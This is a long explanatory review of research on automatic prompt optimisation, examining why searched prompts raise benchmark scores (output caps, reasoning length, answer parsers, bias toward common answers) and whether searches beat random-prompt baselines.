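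A second test measured how the components of one prompt affected accuracy. In five separate searches for Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSR, the best prompts all had the same seven components: a role, a duty, a tone of voice, a reframing of the options as objects, a list of prohibitions, a description of the output and a final format. The researchers started with only the format and added the other components one at a time, each time choosing the one that gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy began close to chance and rose with the duty, the voice and the role. It fell with the output description and the reframing, then rose the most with the prohibitions.

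Batorski and colleagues conclude that the full structure matters because no component works alone. But their test adds components in one order and doesn't remove each one separately from the full prompt. Two of the additions lowered accuracy, so a prompt without them might have done as well or better. The comparison also favors the full prompt, because the search selected it for its score and didn't select the partial versions that way.

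Length doesn't seem to explain the results. PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long as the spurious ones on average.

#### Moving prompts to other tasks and models

Prompts found for OLMo-3-7B mostly did worse on other benchmarks and models. With prompts found on MedQA, the model scored 14.2% on GSM8K, compared with 89.7% with prompts found on GSM8K. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same MedQA prompts gave 0.1%. Batorski and colleagues see this as a sign that spurious prompts depend on a particular pairing of model and benchmark.

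Scores near zero probably have a simpler cause, the required answer format. The multiple-choice prompts printed for MuSR, GPQA and MMLU-Pro all end by requiring an option letter, and the MedQA prompts presumably do the same. GSM8K questions have no options, so a model that obeyed would always be wrong. Using GSM8K prompts on MedQA lowered scores less. Llama-3.2-1B scored 37.2% on MedQA with OLMo-3-7B's GSM8K prompts, about one point less than with the MedQA prompts.

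Prompts transferred better between benchmarks with the same answer format. OLMo-3-7B scored 84.8% on GSM8K with prompts found for MATH500. It scored 37.6% on MATH500 with prompts found for GSM8K, one point lower than with prompts found for MATH500 itself. Transfer between models had mixed results. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B lost two points by using OLMo-3-7B's prompts instead of its own, while Qwen3.5-0.8B lost 15.

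The universal prompts are also hard to reconcile with a special match between prompt and benchmark. On Qwen3.5-27B, one universal prompt per search did as well on average as prompts found separately for each of the seven benchmarks.

### A possible explanation: the output cap

The universal prompt for Qwen3.5-27B is a plain order to be brief, with no story. It tells the model to apply a filter that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and to return only the result.

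Brevity could have raised scores in this study for a reason unrelated to reasoning. An appendix lists an output cap of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps to solve, according to EvalScope, a tool for testing models. A model that restates the question, explains each step and adds headings can easily run out of space before it gives a final answer. If *t* is the share of responses that hit the cap before the answer, and *A<sub>f</sub>* is the accuracy of the responses that finish, then

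$$\text{score} \approx A_f\,(1-t)$$

Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems it has room to finish. If 30% of its responses are too long under one prompt and 5% under another, it will score about 67% with the first and 90% with the second, even though its mathematical ability is the same.

Batorski and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so it remains an inference, but several of their results fit it:

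- On OpenBookQA, where a short answer is usually enough, spurious prompts gave Qwen3.5-27B no advantage.
- Analogical prompting, which asks a model to write out similar problems before solving the one in front of it, was the worst general-purpose prompt on GSM8K for three of the four models and second worst for the other.
- PromptWizard brought OLMo-3-7B to 88.8% on GSM8K but the much larger Qwen3.5-27B to only 83.1%. Longer answers from the larger model would account for this odd result.
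- The generator's instructions for GSM8K allow prompts to ask for brief answers and suggest mechanisms such as "one final utterance". The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B includes "Keep your words minimal and heavy."

Qwen, the model's developer, also reports a much higher MMLU-Pro score for Qwen3.5-27B: 86.1%, compared with between 41% and 49% for the general-purpose prompts in this study. Qwen's example requests allow at least 32,768 output tokens, and by default the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, 256 tokens would rarely be enough to reach an answer, so Batorski and colleagues probably turned it off, although they don't list this among their settings. The smallest target, Qwen3.5-0.8B, needed no such change because its reasoning is off by default. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests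 that the model had far less room to work out its answers than it normally would.

The MATH500 prompts fit this explanation less well. Qwen3.5-27B's prompt asks for a hushed narrative about a scribe copying a forbidden text, which should make responses longer. The model might have skipped both the narrative and most of its working, but Batorski and colleagues don't publish the responses that would show whether it did. The universal prompts, which ask for less text, scored 50.7% on the same benchmark with Qwen3.5-27B and 46.7% with OLMo-3-7B, while the narrative prompts scored 46.0% and 38.7%.

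It also matters whether the general-purpose prompts and PromptWizard ran under the same cap. If they did, the comparison was even-handed but favored brevity. If they had more room, the cap can't explain their low scores. The appendix lists the cap among the general inference settings, which suggests that it applied to everything. The code could settle the question, but the repository the paper links to, Batorskq's *spurious*, contained only a title two days after the paper came out.

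Batorski and colleagues acknowledge some of their paper's limits. The search needs labelled questions, and they leave larger models and other inference settings to future work. They also ran the search repeatedly and printed enough of their prompts for readers to notice the hidden instructions. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply. In mid-June 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and discuss papers, had no comments.

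## Why do the prompts that searches find work?

If the 256-token cap explains why the prompts of Batorski and colleagues did well on GSM8K, those prompts raised the score without improving the model's mathematics. Prompts that describe the task openly can do the same. A found prompt can raise a score in at least five ways:

- It gives the model knowledge of the task, such as a rule for deciding difficult cases.
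- It makes the model write out its reasoning before answering, or stops it from doing so.
- It makes responses longer or shorter, which affects how many of them finish before the output cap.
- It gets the model to write answers in a form that the scoring program can read.
- It makes the model give a common answer more often, whether or not the model can tell which questions that answer fits.

One instruction can work in several of these ways at once. "Think step by step" adds both reasoning and length, and a tight output limit can cut off more correct answers than the added reasoning gains.

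### Searching with the wrong answers

Searches that use written criticism ought to add task knowledge, because the generator sees questions, the target model's answers and the correct answers. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving the generator wrong answers labelled as correct.

The experiments all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three tasks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Web of Lies has puzzles in which characters accuse each other of lying, and the model must decide whether three of them tell the truth. Multistep Arithmetic has calculations with newly invented operators. Each search took ten steps and used three of its 30 training questions at a time. At each step, the model commented on the answers, turned those comments into advice about the prompt, and rewrote the prompt.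 A simpler version did all this in a single step.

In the "naive" condition, every new prompt replaced the old one. In the "validated" condition, the search wrote three new prompts at each step, tested them on 50 validation questions, and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt. The validated condition used so many tokens that Melcer and colleagues ran only five trials per configuration, compared with 30 in the naive condition.

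The wrong answer was the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the true result plus a random integer between −10 and 10 for arithmetic. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout. If the searches had learned from these labels, they would have learned something false.

Accuracy was not significantly lower with wrong labels in any of the 12 comparisons, four for each task. But a test with few trials can easily miss a real drop. If wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations of its trial-to-trial variation, the test would detect the drop 79% of the time with 30 trials per condition, but only 12% of the time with five. The validated comparisons, which had five, are therefore almost no evidence either way, and even the naive ones, which had 30, could have missed a smaller drop.

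Melcer and colleagues think these searches mostly find general advice, such as to write out the reasoning, avoid concluding "unknown" or stay within the length limit, and rarely learn from any particular question. The searches would therefore find most of the same advice even if the labels were wrong.

Removing the labels altogether lowered accuracy significantly on Web of Lies in the naive trials, but not on the other two tasks. This is probably because even a wrong label shows what sort of answer the puzzle requires. As long as most of the random labels included a definite yes or no, the generator could still infer that the model was answering "unknown" too often.

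Some searches used no questions. Melcer and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy on any task when they had the model reword the prompt without changing its meaning. When they had it rewrite the prompt to improve quality and accuracy, results were significantly better on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. On Web of Lies, the test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.9995 in the naive trials, which suggests that these rewritten prompts did worse than the original.

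Feedback still helped beyond general advice about prompts. Searches with correct labels beat the "improve" prompts on Multistep Arithmetic in both conditions and on Web of Lies in the naive condition. These results come from one model and one implementation, and Melcer and colleagues warn that they varied a lot between trials.

### Removing one part of a prompt

To find out what made one prompt work, Melcer and colleagues took apart a long one that did especially well on Web of Lies. They divided it into eight sections and made two kinds of test prompt, one with a single section missing and one with a single section alone. Write *p* for the full prompt, *p*<sub>−k</sub> for the prompt without section *k*, *p*<sub>k</sub> for section *k* alone, and *p*<sub>0</sub> for the starting prompt. The useful comparisons are then

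$$A(p) - A(p_{-k}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(p_k) - A(p_0)$$

One way to measure a section's effect is to remove it from the full prompt and see how much accuracy drops. Another is to test the section by itself and see how much accuracy it adds. Both tests are necessary because prompts contain repetition. If two sections give the same advice, removing either one may change nothing, even though the advice matters.

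The third section produced the improvement. It told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers, so it should never accept "unknown" prematurely. The claim is false, since a few of the characters are impossible to classify, but the instruction helped because the model answered "unknown" far too often and was usually wrong when it did.

The false claim came from an error during the search. In that run, the generator received judgements from a critic model instead of the correct answers. On one puzzle, the target model answered "unknown" for all three characters. The critic wrongly judged that all three told the truth, although the puzzle did not determine whether one of them did. The model writing the feedback then generalised this to every puzzle, and the rule entered the prompt. Searches that used the correct answers usually produced milder advice, such as trying several approaches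 before concluding "unknown". That advice was more accurate, but the target model often stopped early anyway and scored lower.

Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *From Monolithic to Modular*. Their optimiser, SAPO, divides a prompt into a role, a context, task instructions and an output format. They changed one part of each final prompt SAPO produced and measured the effect on five tasks. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

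| Change to the final prompt | GSM8K | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original task instructions | −28.0 | −10.4 |
| Remove the output format | +2.1 | −3.5 |
| Remove the role | −8.0 | −2.9 |
| Restore the original context | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The rewritten task instructions clearly mattered most. However, task instructions can contain both facts about the task and requests to show working, so this result doesn't explain why rewriting them helped. The output format mattered more on some tasks than it did on average. Removing it lowered the score by 8.4 points on TweetEval, where the model has to classify tweets with fixed labels.

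Knowledge taken from a few training questions can also be too narrow to help. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) follows an optimiser that learns from errors on a task of judging whether one statement contradicts or follows from another. The optimiser's first revision of the prompt added mostly general guidance and raised the score. Later revisions added rules and phrasings memorised from particular examples, which failed to generalise and sometimes lowered the score.

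### Comparing answer frequencies

Melcer and colleagues call the ban on "unknown" *prevalence hacking* because it raises accuracy by discouraging a rare answer. A model can become much more accurate this way without getting better at recognising when the rare answer is correct.

Suppose ten of 100 puzzles can't be solved. With the first prompt, the model answers "unknown" on eight of those ten, but also on 45 of the other 90. With the second prompt, it answers "unknown" on five of the ten and 18 of the 90. It therefore chooses correctly between "unknown" and a definite answer on 77 puzzles, up from 53.

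Signal detection theory separates the two possible causes of such a change. Let *H* be the share of unsolvable puzzles on which the model answers "unknown", and *F* the share of solvable ones on which it does so. With *z* as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The first number, *d*′, measures how well the model distinguishes unsolvable puzzles from solvable ones. The second, *c*, measures how biased it is against answering "unknown". In the example, *H* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and *F* falls from 0.5 to 0.2. *d*′ stays at 0.84 while *c* rises from −0.42 to +0.42, so the whole improvement comes from the change in bias.

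Balanced accuracy, which GrIPS uses, also exposes this. If the score counts unsolvable and solvable puzzles equally, it is 65% under both prompts.

This calculation would help interpret the Web of Lies result. The section that banned "unknown" also advised the model to test assumptions and eliminate possibilities, so removing the whole section doesn't separate the effects of the ban and the advice. If the ban explains the result, *c* should rise and *d*′ should stay about the same. If the advice improved the model's reasoning, *d*′ should rise too. Melcer and colleagues don't report the answer frequencies needed to check.

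Other studies suggest that prompts often affect *c* more than *d*′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same formulas to separate how readily a model refuses requests from how well it distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias a model towards one answer mostly changed *c*. It shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons in which no condition was saturated, while *d*′ did so in only three of them.

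### Reasoning and response length

Many of the prompts that searches find ask the model to write out its reasoning, such as OPRO's advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how much this can matter by giving models mathematics problems with 31 prompts, which asked for anything from a bare answer to full working. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

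| Instruction | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 42% | 10 |
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79% | 222 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% | 189 |
| Respond in Chinese | 75% | 326 |

For the stronger models, nearly all the prompts fell on a single curve relating length to accuracy. Having some room to reason affected accuracy much more than the style of the reasoning did.

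Lee and colleagues propose that each question *i* has a *token complexity* τ<sub>i</sub>, the minimum number of tokens a given model needs to solve it. If *t* is the length of the response, then

$$\text{correct}_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t \ge \tau_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the best threshold for each question, this rule correctly classified about 90% to 97% of responses as right or wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. However, the thresholds were fitted to the same responses, which makes high accuracy easier to reach, and any question that a model always or never solves fits the rule automatically. There are also exceptions to the curve. Llama 3.3 70B scored 63% when it used only numbers and equations, with an average of 304 tokens, but 70% when it used bullet points, with an average of 194.

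Even so, the 39-point gap between a bare answer and full working is larger than most gains reported for prompt searches, so a found prompt could do well simply because it gets the model to write more than the comparison prompt does. A fair test would compare it with a plain prompt that produces responses of about the same length. The 2024 models in this experiment did not reason by default before answering, and the effect is probably smaller on models that do.

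### Changing the output cap

A prompt that elicits more reasoning can also make the model's response hit the output cap. Han and Kim (2026) came across this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* while studying whether a search for higher accuracy would make a model neglect the other instructions in its prompt, as they suspected. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs.

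For HotpotQA, the initial prompt told the model to return only a JSON object (structured text that programs can read) with an answer of at most 20 words and the titles of the supporting paragraphs. If the text didn't contain the answer, the model had to write "UNANSWERABLE". GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then rewrote the prompt to raise exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the target model, answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts. Each search could make up to 500 calls to the target model, and responses could contain at most 200 tokens in both the search and the test.

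Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, while the share of responses that broke the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points, which at first supported the hypothesis. Han and Kim then noticed that violations of different rules rose and fell together. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from responses with no readable JSON object, which their scoring counted as breaking every content rule. All 1,629 unreadable responses in the study were exactly 200 tokens long, because the model had started writing out its reasoning and reached the length limit before it got to the object.

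They tested the same prompts again with a cap of 1,024 tokens, with these results:

| Measure | Cap | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer extracted | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net increase in citation violations | 200 | n/a | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
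| | 1,024 | n/a | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Correctly wrote "UNANSWERABLE" | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

The broken citations disappeared, and MIPROv2 went from last place to first. Its lead over GEPA at the larger cap is only 1.7 points on 300 answerable questions, too little to show which is better. But its score rose by 23 points, and someone who had compared the optimisers only at 200 tokens would have dismissed MIPROv2. Han and Kim decided on this second test after seeing the first results and ran no significance tests on it, so it is exploratory. The result still strongly supports their explanation, because only the cap changed and all 4,500 responses finished.

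The earlier truncation formula fits these numbers well. At 200 tokens, MIPROv2's prompts lost about three quarters of their responses on unanswerable questions, which leaves a loss of about one third on answerable ones. Multiplying 63.9% by two thirds gives about 43%, close to the 40.6% Han and Kim measured.

More generally, if *A*(*p*, *L*) is the accuracy of prompt *p* at cap *L*, the gain over a comparison prompt *p*<sub>0</sub> is

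$$G(L) = A(p,L) - A(p_0,L)$$

MIPROv2's gain was 21.3 points with a 200-token cap and 44.6 with a 1,024-token cap, so the smaller cap hid more than half of the improvement. If a prompt works only because it keeps answers short, its gain should instead shrink as the cap grows. Running the spurious prompts and their comparison prompts with a cap of several thousand tokens would show whether brevity explains their results.

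Searches can choose prompts that elicit long answers even under a tight cap. Han and Kim's did so under the 200-token cap, because the extra correct answers outweighed the truncated ones. Their initial prompt produced almost no visible reasoning, so adding reasoning could help a lot. Batorski and colleagues' step-by-step instructions already asked for reasoning, so more of it would have helped less.

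Reasoning probably explains only part of the improvement that Han and Kim measured. At the larger cap, the optimised prompts produced reasoning before the JSON object in 26% to 62% of responses, compared with 2.7% for the initial prompt. When Han and Kim ran new searches that gave no credit to responses that broke a rule, GEPA's prompts elicited less reasoning, and their exact match at 1,024 tokens fell from 62.2% to 54.9%. Exact match for TextGrad's prompts fell from 54.9% to 42.8%. These results fit the idea that reasoning helped, but the new prompts also differed in other ways.

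On SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, optimisation raised exact match from 35% to between 72% and 78%, with no extraction failures. Such questions usually need little reasoning, so the prompts may just have led the model to phrase its answers like the reference answers.

### Changing the answer parser

The parser is the program that extracts the answer from the model's response. Changing it takes the least compute of these tests, because a researcher can apply a new parser to saved responses without calling the model again.

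Han and Kim scored exact match with a tolerant parser that took the first JSON object anywhere in the response. A strict parser would accept only responses that contained a valid object and nothing else. With the initial prompt, 90.4% of HotpotQA responses failed that standard, mostly because the model put formatting marks around the object.

The choice of parser can change which optimiser looks best. At 200 tokens, GEPA's prompts had the highest exact match under the tolerant parser, 53.6%, but only 19.2% of their responses (about 86 of 450) were strictly valid. Even if all 86 were correct answers to answerable questions, exact match under a strict parser would be only 29%. TextGrad's prompts produced strictly valid responses 63.6% of the time, so they would probably have come first under a strict parser.

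A prompt found by search can help by specifying the format a task requires. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tried six search methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. HelpSteer2, which requires rubric-based ratings in JSON, was the only task on which all six methods improved the average score. The best method raised it from 68.0 to 74.8, and the three methods that passed 74 had independently found the same structured format. On the other tasks, which accept ordinary prose, the best methods gained 0.6 to 1.1 points.

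Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps when a model can produce a useful format but doesn't do so by default. Their evidence is one task out of four, and they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The benefit also depended on the model. On Amazon Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved the HelpSteer2 score, by 2.1 points.

Mistakes in extracting answers can affect any comparison of prompts. Batorski and colleagues mention earlier work arguing that some reports overstate prompt sensitivity because they use rigid answer matching.

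### Which edits go with gains and losses

Another approach is to look for patterns across many revisions made during searches. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) does this with 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 searches, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity and irrelevant content, and a program looked for added phrases such as "make sure to" or "concisely".

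For each kind of edit, they compared revisions that included it with revisions that didn't. Let *Y<sub>i</sub>* be the change in accuracy after revision *i*. They took the weighted average change in each group *g* and subtracted one from the other:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{edit}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no edit}}, \qquad \bar{Y}_{g} = \frac{\sum_{i\in g} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i\in g} w_i}$$

The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* make the two groups more alike in features measured before the edit, such as the model, the dataset and the length of the old prompt. Four of 75 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests:

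| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Adding instructions to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| Encouraging the model to monitor its reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |

The logic result is the most consistent, with losses on both of its datasets. It also makes sense if brief answers leave out necessary reasoning. The mathematics result comes mostly from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points. On GSM8K the difference was −1.9 points, based on only 14 edits. Gong and Wen write in their conclusion that every result involves at least two datasets, but their breakdown shows that both sequential results come from one dataset, where the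 model joins the last letters of words.

Gong and Wen state that these associations don't establish causes. An optimiser may add "make sure to" when a prompt is already failing, and the weights can't fully correct for that. Revisions also change several things at once. For example, instructions to reason and instructions such as "make sure to" appeared together in 24% of the pairs.

In the search data, adding phrases about reasoning was associated with a 4.8-point loss on mathematics, although this was not significant after correction. But when Gong and Wen added a structured request for step-by-step reasoning to a prompt for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%. The gain may not come from the reasoning request alone, because the new prompt also told the model to mark its final answer, which may have made the answer easier for the scoring program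 to extract. Reading the responses to the original prompt would show how many contained a correct answer that the program had missed.

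## Does searching beat trying random prompts?

A prompt search tests many candidates and keeps the best, which raises accuracy even if the generator learns nothing from the scores. Knowing why the best prompt works doesn't show that the search needed feedback to find it. To find out whether the feedback helped, a researcher has to compare the search with random prompts that went through the same selection.

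### Four random baselines

Researchers use four kinds of random prompt, and each one leaves out something different:

| Baseline | Where the candidates come from | What a search's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | A program draws tokens from the model's vocabulary | Fluent language, task knowledge and feedback together |
| Fluent unrelated text | A language model writes text without seeing the task | Task knowledge and feedback |
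| Blind generation | The search's own generator sees the task but no scores | Feedback alone |
| Meaning-preserving rewrites | A model rewords the starting prompt | Changing what the prompt says, not just how it says it |

Blind generation is the closest control because the generator has the same information about the task as the search, except the scores. The other controls help explain a result. For example, if random tokens do as well as fluent unrelated text, coherent language adds nothing.

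Each baseline needs as many candidates as the search had. Let *A*<sub>one</sub> be the average accuracy of a single random prompt, and *A*<sub>best</sub> the accuracy, on new questions, of the winner among *K* random prompts. The lead of a search that also tried *K* candidates then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{search}} - A_{\text{one}} = (A_{\text{search}} - A_{\text{best}}) + (A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{one}})$$

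The second part is the benefit of selection, which anyone gets by trying *K* prompts and keeping the best. Comparing the search's best prompt with one random prompt credits the search with both parts. The study of spurious prompts by Batorski and colleagues doesn't report how accurate random unrelated prompts were, so it can't separate the two.

The baseline also needs to use the same questions as the search and the same rule for selecting a final prompt. Easier questions can put either method ahead. If one method selects its prompt using 200 validation questions and the other uses 20, the first will choose better even when the candidates are equally good.

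### The best of 160 random strings

The best-known test of random tokens is *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which looked for good separators. A separator is a short string between the text to classify and the model's answer. A person might write "This is a good movie. Answer:", while a random separator could replace "Answer:" with "!@#?&". The researchers drew 160 random strings, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and measured the best one on a separate test set. They also gave OPRO, which shows its generator earlier prompts with their scores, 160 candidates, in 40 steps of four.

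The experiments used nine text-classification tasks and eight models. The table gives average accuracy for the seven models in the main comparison. A language model generated the fluent phrases without any information about the task.

| Target model | "Answer:" | One random string | Best of 160 random strings | Best of 160 fluent phrases | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5% | 46.9% | 62.3% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
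| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 45.1% | 61.5% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 60.8% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 60.7% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 76.3% | 81.9% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Average | 65.3% | 60.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 71.4% |

On average, OPRO beat a single random string by 10.8 points. Selection alone accounts for 10.6 of those points, leaving 0.2 for the rest of the method. Blind generation, in which the generator sees a few training examples, was only slightly better than random strings. Lu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 0.9%.

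Random strings did less well against EvoPrompt, the evolutionary method. On the eighth model, a version of LLaMA, random strings averaged 73.7% over seven tasks, compared with 76.0% for blind generation and 77.1% for the better version of EvoPrompt. Most of the gap between random strings and EvoPrompt came from one task, judging whether a sentence is subjective, where random strings trailed by 15 points.

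These results are weaker evidence against searching than they seem. Each model generated its own candidates, and Lu and colleagues doubt that GPT-2 could understand OPRO's long instructions. OPRO also had only a tenth of the 1,600 candidates that its default settings allow. The models are old, and a separator of a few tokens is too short to contain the rules or advice that a full instruction can.

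The human baseline, the single word "Answer:", was weak too. On a news-classification task, about 40% of random separators beat it. When random prompts beat a baseline that often, a search is almost certain to beat it. Even if only one random prompt in a hundred beat the baseline, a pool of 160 would have about an 80% chance of containing one that did.

Lu and colleagues also ran a small test on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. Random strings averaged 37.8%, "Let's think step by step" scored 38.3%, and the best of 160 strings reached 47.3%. The scores are consistent with a set of only 64 questions, and the researchers seem to have picked and evaluated the best string on the same questions. If all 160 strings were truly 37.8% accurate, and any two strings' results on the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the best would still score about 49% by chance. The whole gain could therefore come from picking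 the string that happened to score highest.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and full instructions. The closest newer work is *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), which inserted meaningless tokens into prompts for mathematics problems. The tokens helped only when placed between the system prompt and the question. At the end of the input, where a separator goes, the model repeated them and got every answer wrong. The study didn't test picking the best of many random strings, so it doesn't show how well that would work today.

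### Rewording the starting prompt

A search might also succeed just by trying many wordings of the same instruction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, using GPT-4 to generate prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. They compared five methods with the same search settings. Each method started with ten prompts and, at each of ten steps, kept the best five and generated two new prompts from each.

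In the baseline, GPT-4 was asked to reword a prompt without changing its meaning, and was given no errors or scores. On many of the four tasks, this baseline did about as well as methods that use written criticism of mistakes, such as ProTeGi. It generally beat OPRO. More elaborate ways of writing criticism did not notably improve on ProTeGi's.

The baseline wasn't fully random, because scores were used to choose which prompts GPT-4 reworded next. The comparison therefore shows that written criticism added little to repeated selection, not that all feedback is useless. The plots also favour methods with erratic results, because they show the best of three runs and the highest test score so far.

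In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 false errors. They flipped the target model's answers on all the training questions and sampled errors from the flipped answers. With Llama 2 as the target, criticism of these false errors led to similar accuracy on three tasks and slightly lower accuracy on the fourth, object counting. GPT-4 seems to have relied mostly on its priors about the tasks.

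### Blind generation against current optimisers

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, late 2026) provides better evidence on feedback. It includes a blind-generation control that works like APE. The generator writes prompts from a few random training examples, and validation scores are used only to select the final prompt.

Chen first tried this control in StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its prompt generator by reinforcement learning, and removed only the training. Both the generator and the target model were Gemma 1.1 7B. The untrained generator did about as well as the trained one on two groups of classification tasks, scoring 77.1% to the trained generator's 76.7% on one and 57.2% to its 57.6% on the other. It was 1.8 points behind on MMLU exam questions, 2.3 behind on a group of text-generation tasks, and 4.4 behind on tasks where the generator has to work out an instruction from examples.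 Extending the search from 30 passes through the training data to 100 closed the 4.4-point gap, so more random candidates could replace training on those tasks.

The second test was against GEPA and used GPT-4.1 mini as both the target and the generator. A rollout here is either one run of the system on a question or one call to the generator.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Blind generation | GEPA | Rollouts (blind / GEPA) |
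|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 1,020 / 6,871 |
| IFBench | 48.1% | 51.5% | 49.8% | 620 / 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 40.3% | 54.7% | 49.7% | 7,068 / 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 920 / 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 320 / 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 620 / 1,839 |
| Average | 50.2% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 1,761 / 3,936 |

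Blind generation matched GEPA's average with less than half the rollouts. But the two methods had equal budgets only on HoVer, where Chen raised blind generation's budget after a first run with 620 rollouts scored 45.7%. Using that first score would lower the blind average to 59.6%. The results also come from single runs, so differences of a few points between benchmarks may not be real.

GEPA's advantage on HotpotQA came partly from its larger budget. With 6,120 rollouts, blind generation reached 63.7%, 1.3 points behind GEPA. But on LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised the validation score and lowered the test score. More candidates don't always make a random baseline stronger, because selecting among them can also overfit.

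#### When the generator needs information it doesn't have

Feedback made a much larger difference in Yang and Shi's *Lineage Is Memory* (2026). They preregistered 1,750 runs on tasks where the starting prompt often leaves out something essential. In one task, the model has to send support requests to six queues, but the prompt doesn't name them. A generator that sees no examples can't guess the names.

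Each prompt search tested the starting prompt and up to seven new ones on the same questions. The table compares three ways of writing the new prompts with GPT-4.1 mini, with results averaged over ten runs. In the second column, the generator always rewrites the starting prompt, but is given four random questions with their correct answers each time. In the third, it rewrites the best prompt so far and is given four questions answered incorrectly with that prompt.

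| Task | Blind, no examples | Random examples, always from the starting prompt | Failures, building on the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming data formats | 27.9% | 55.4% | 91.7% |
| Converting dates | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Routing requests | 0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Customer-service replies | 5.6% | 43.1% | 98.1% |
| ScoNe (inference with negation) | 89.7% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| Banking77 (12 customer intents) | 0% | 19.4% | 37.2% |
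| Translation errors | 55.6% | 61.1% | 65.3% |

Part of the gain comes from the examples, which give the generator the missing names and rules. Much of the rest comes from building on the best prompt. Four examples can't show six queue names, so a search that always returns to the starting prompt keeps losing names it had already added. Editing the best prompt keeps those names and lets the search give the generator questions about the ones still missing.

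On Banking77, Yang and Shi added an instruction for the generator to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback into the prompt. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 85.6% when the search built on its best prompt. When the search returned to the starting prompt each time and was given the same four failures, accuracy with the same instruction was only 31.7%.

On date conversion and ScoNe, where GPT-4.1 mini already performed well, blind generation did about as well as the full search. Yang and Shi acknowledge that several of their tasks favour methods that accumulate rules, so the average gain is a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks. The contrast between tasks is more useful and may explain why Chen found a much smaller difference. A few examples are often enough to convey an answer format or a general strategy, but not a long list of facts.

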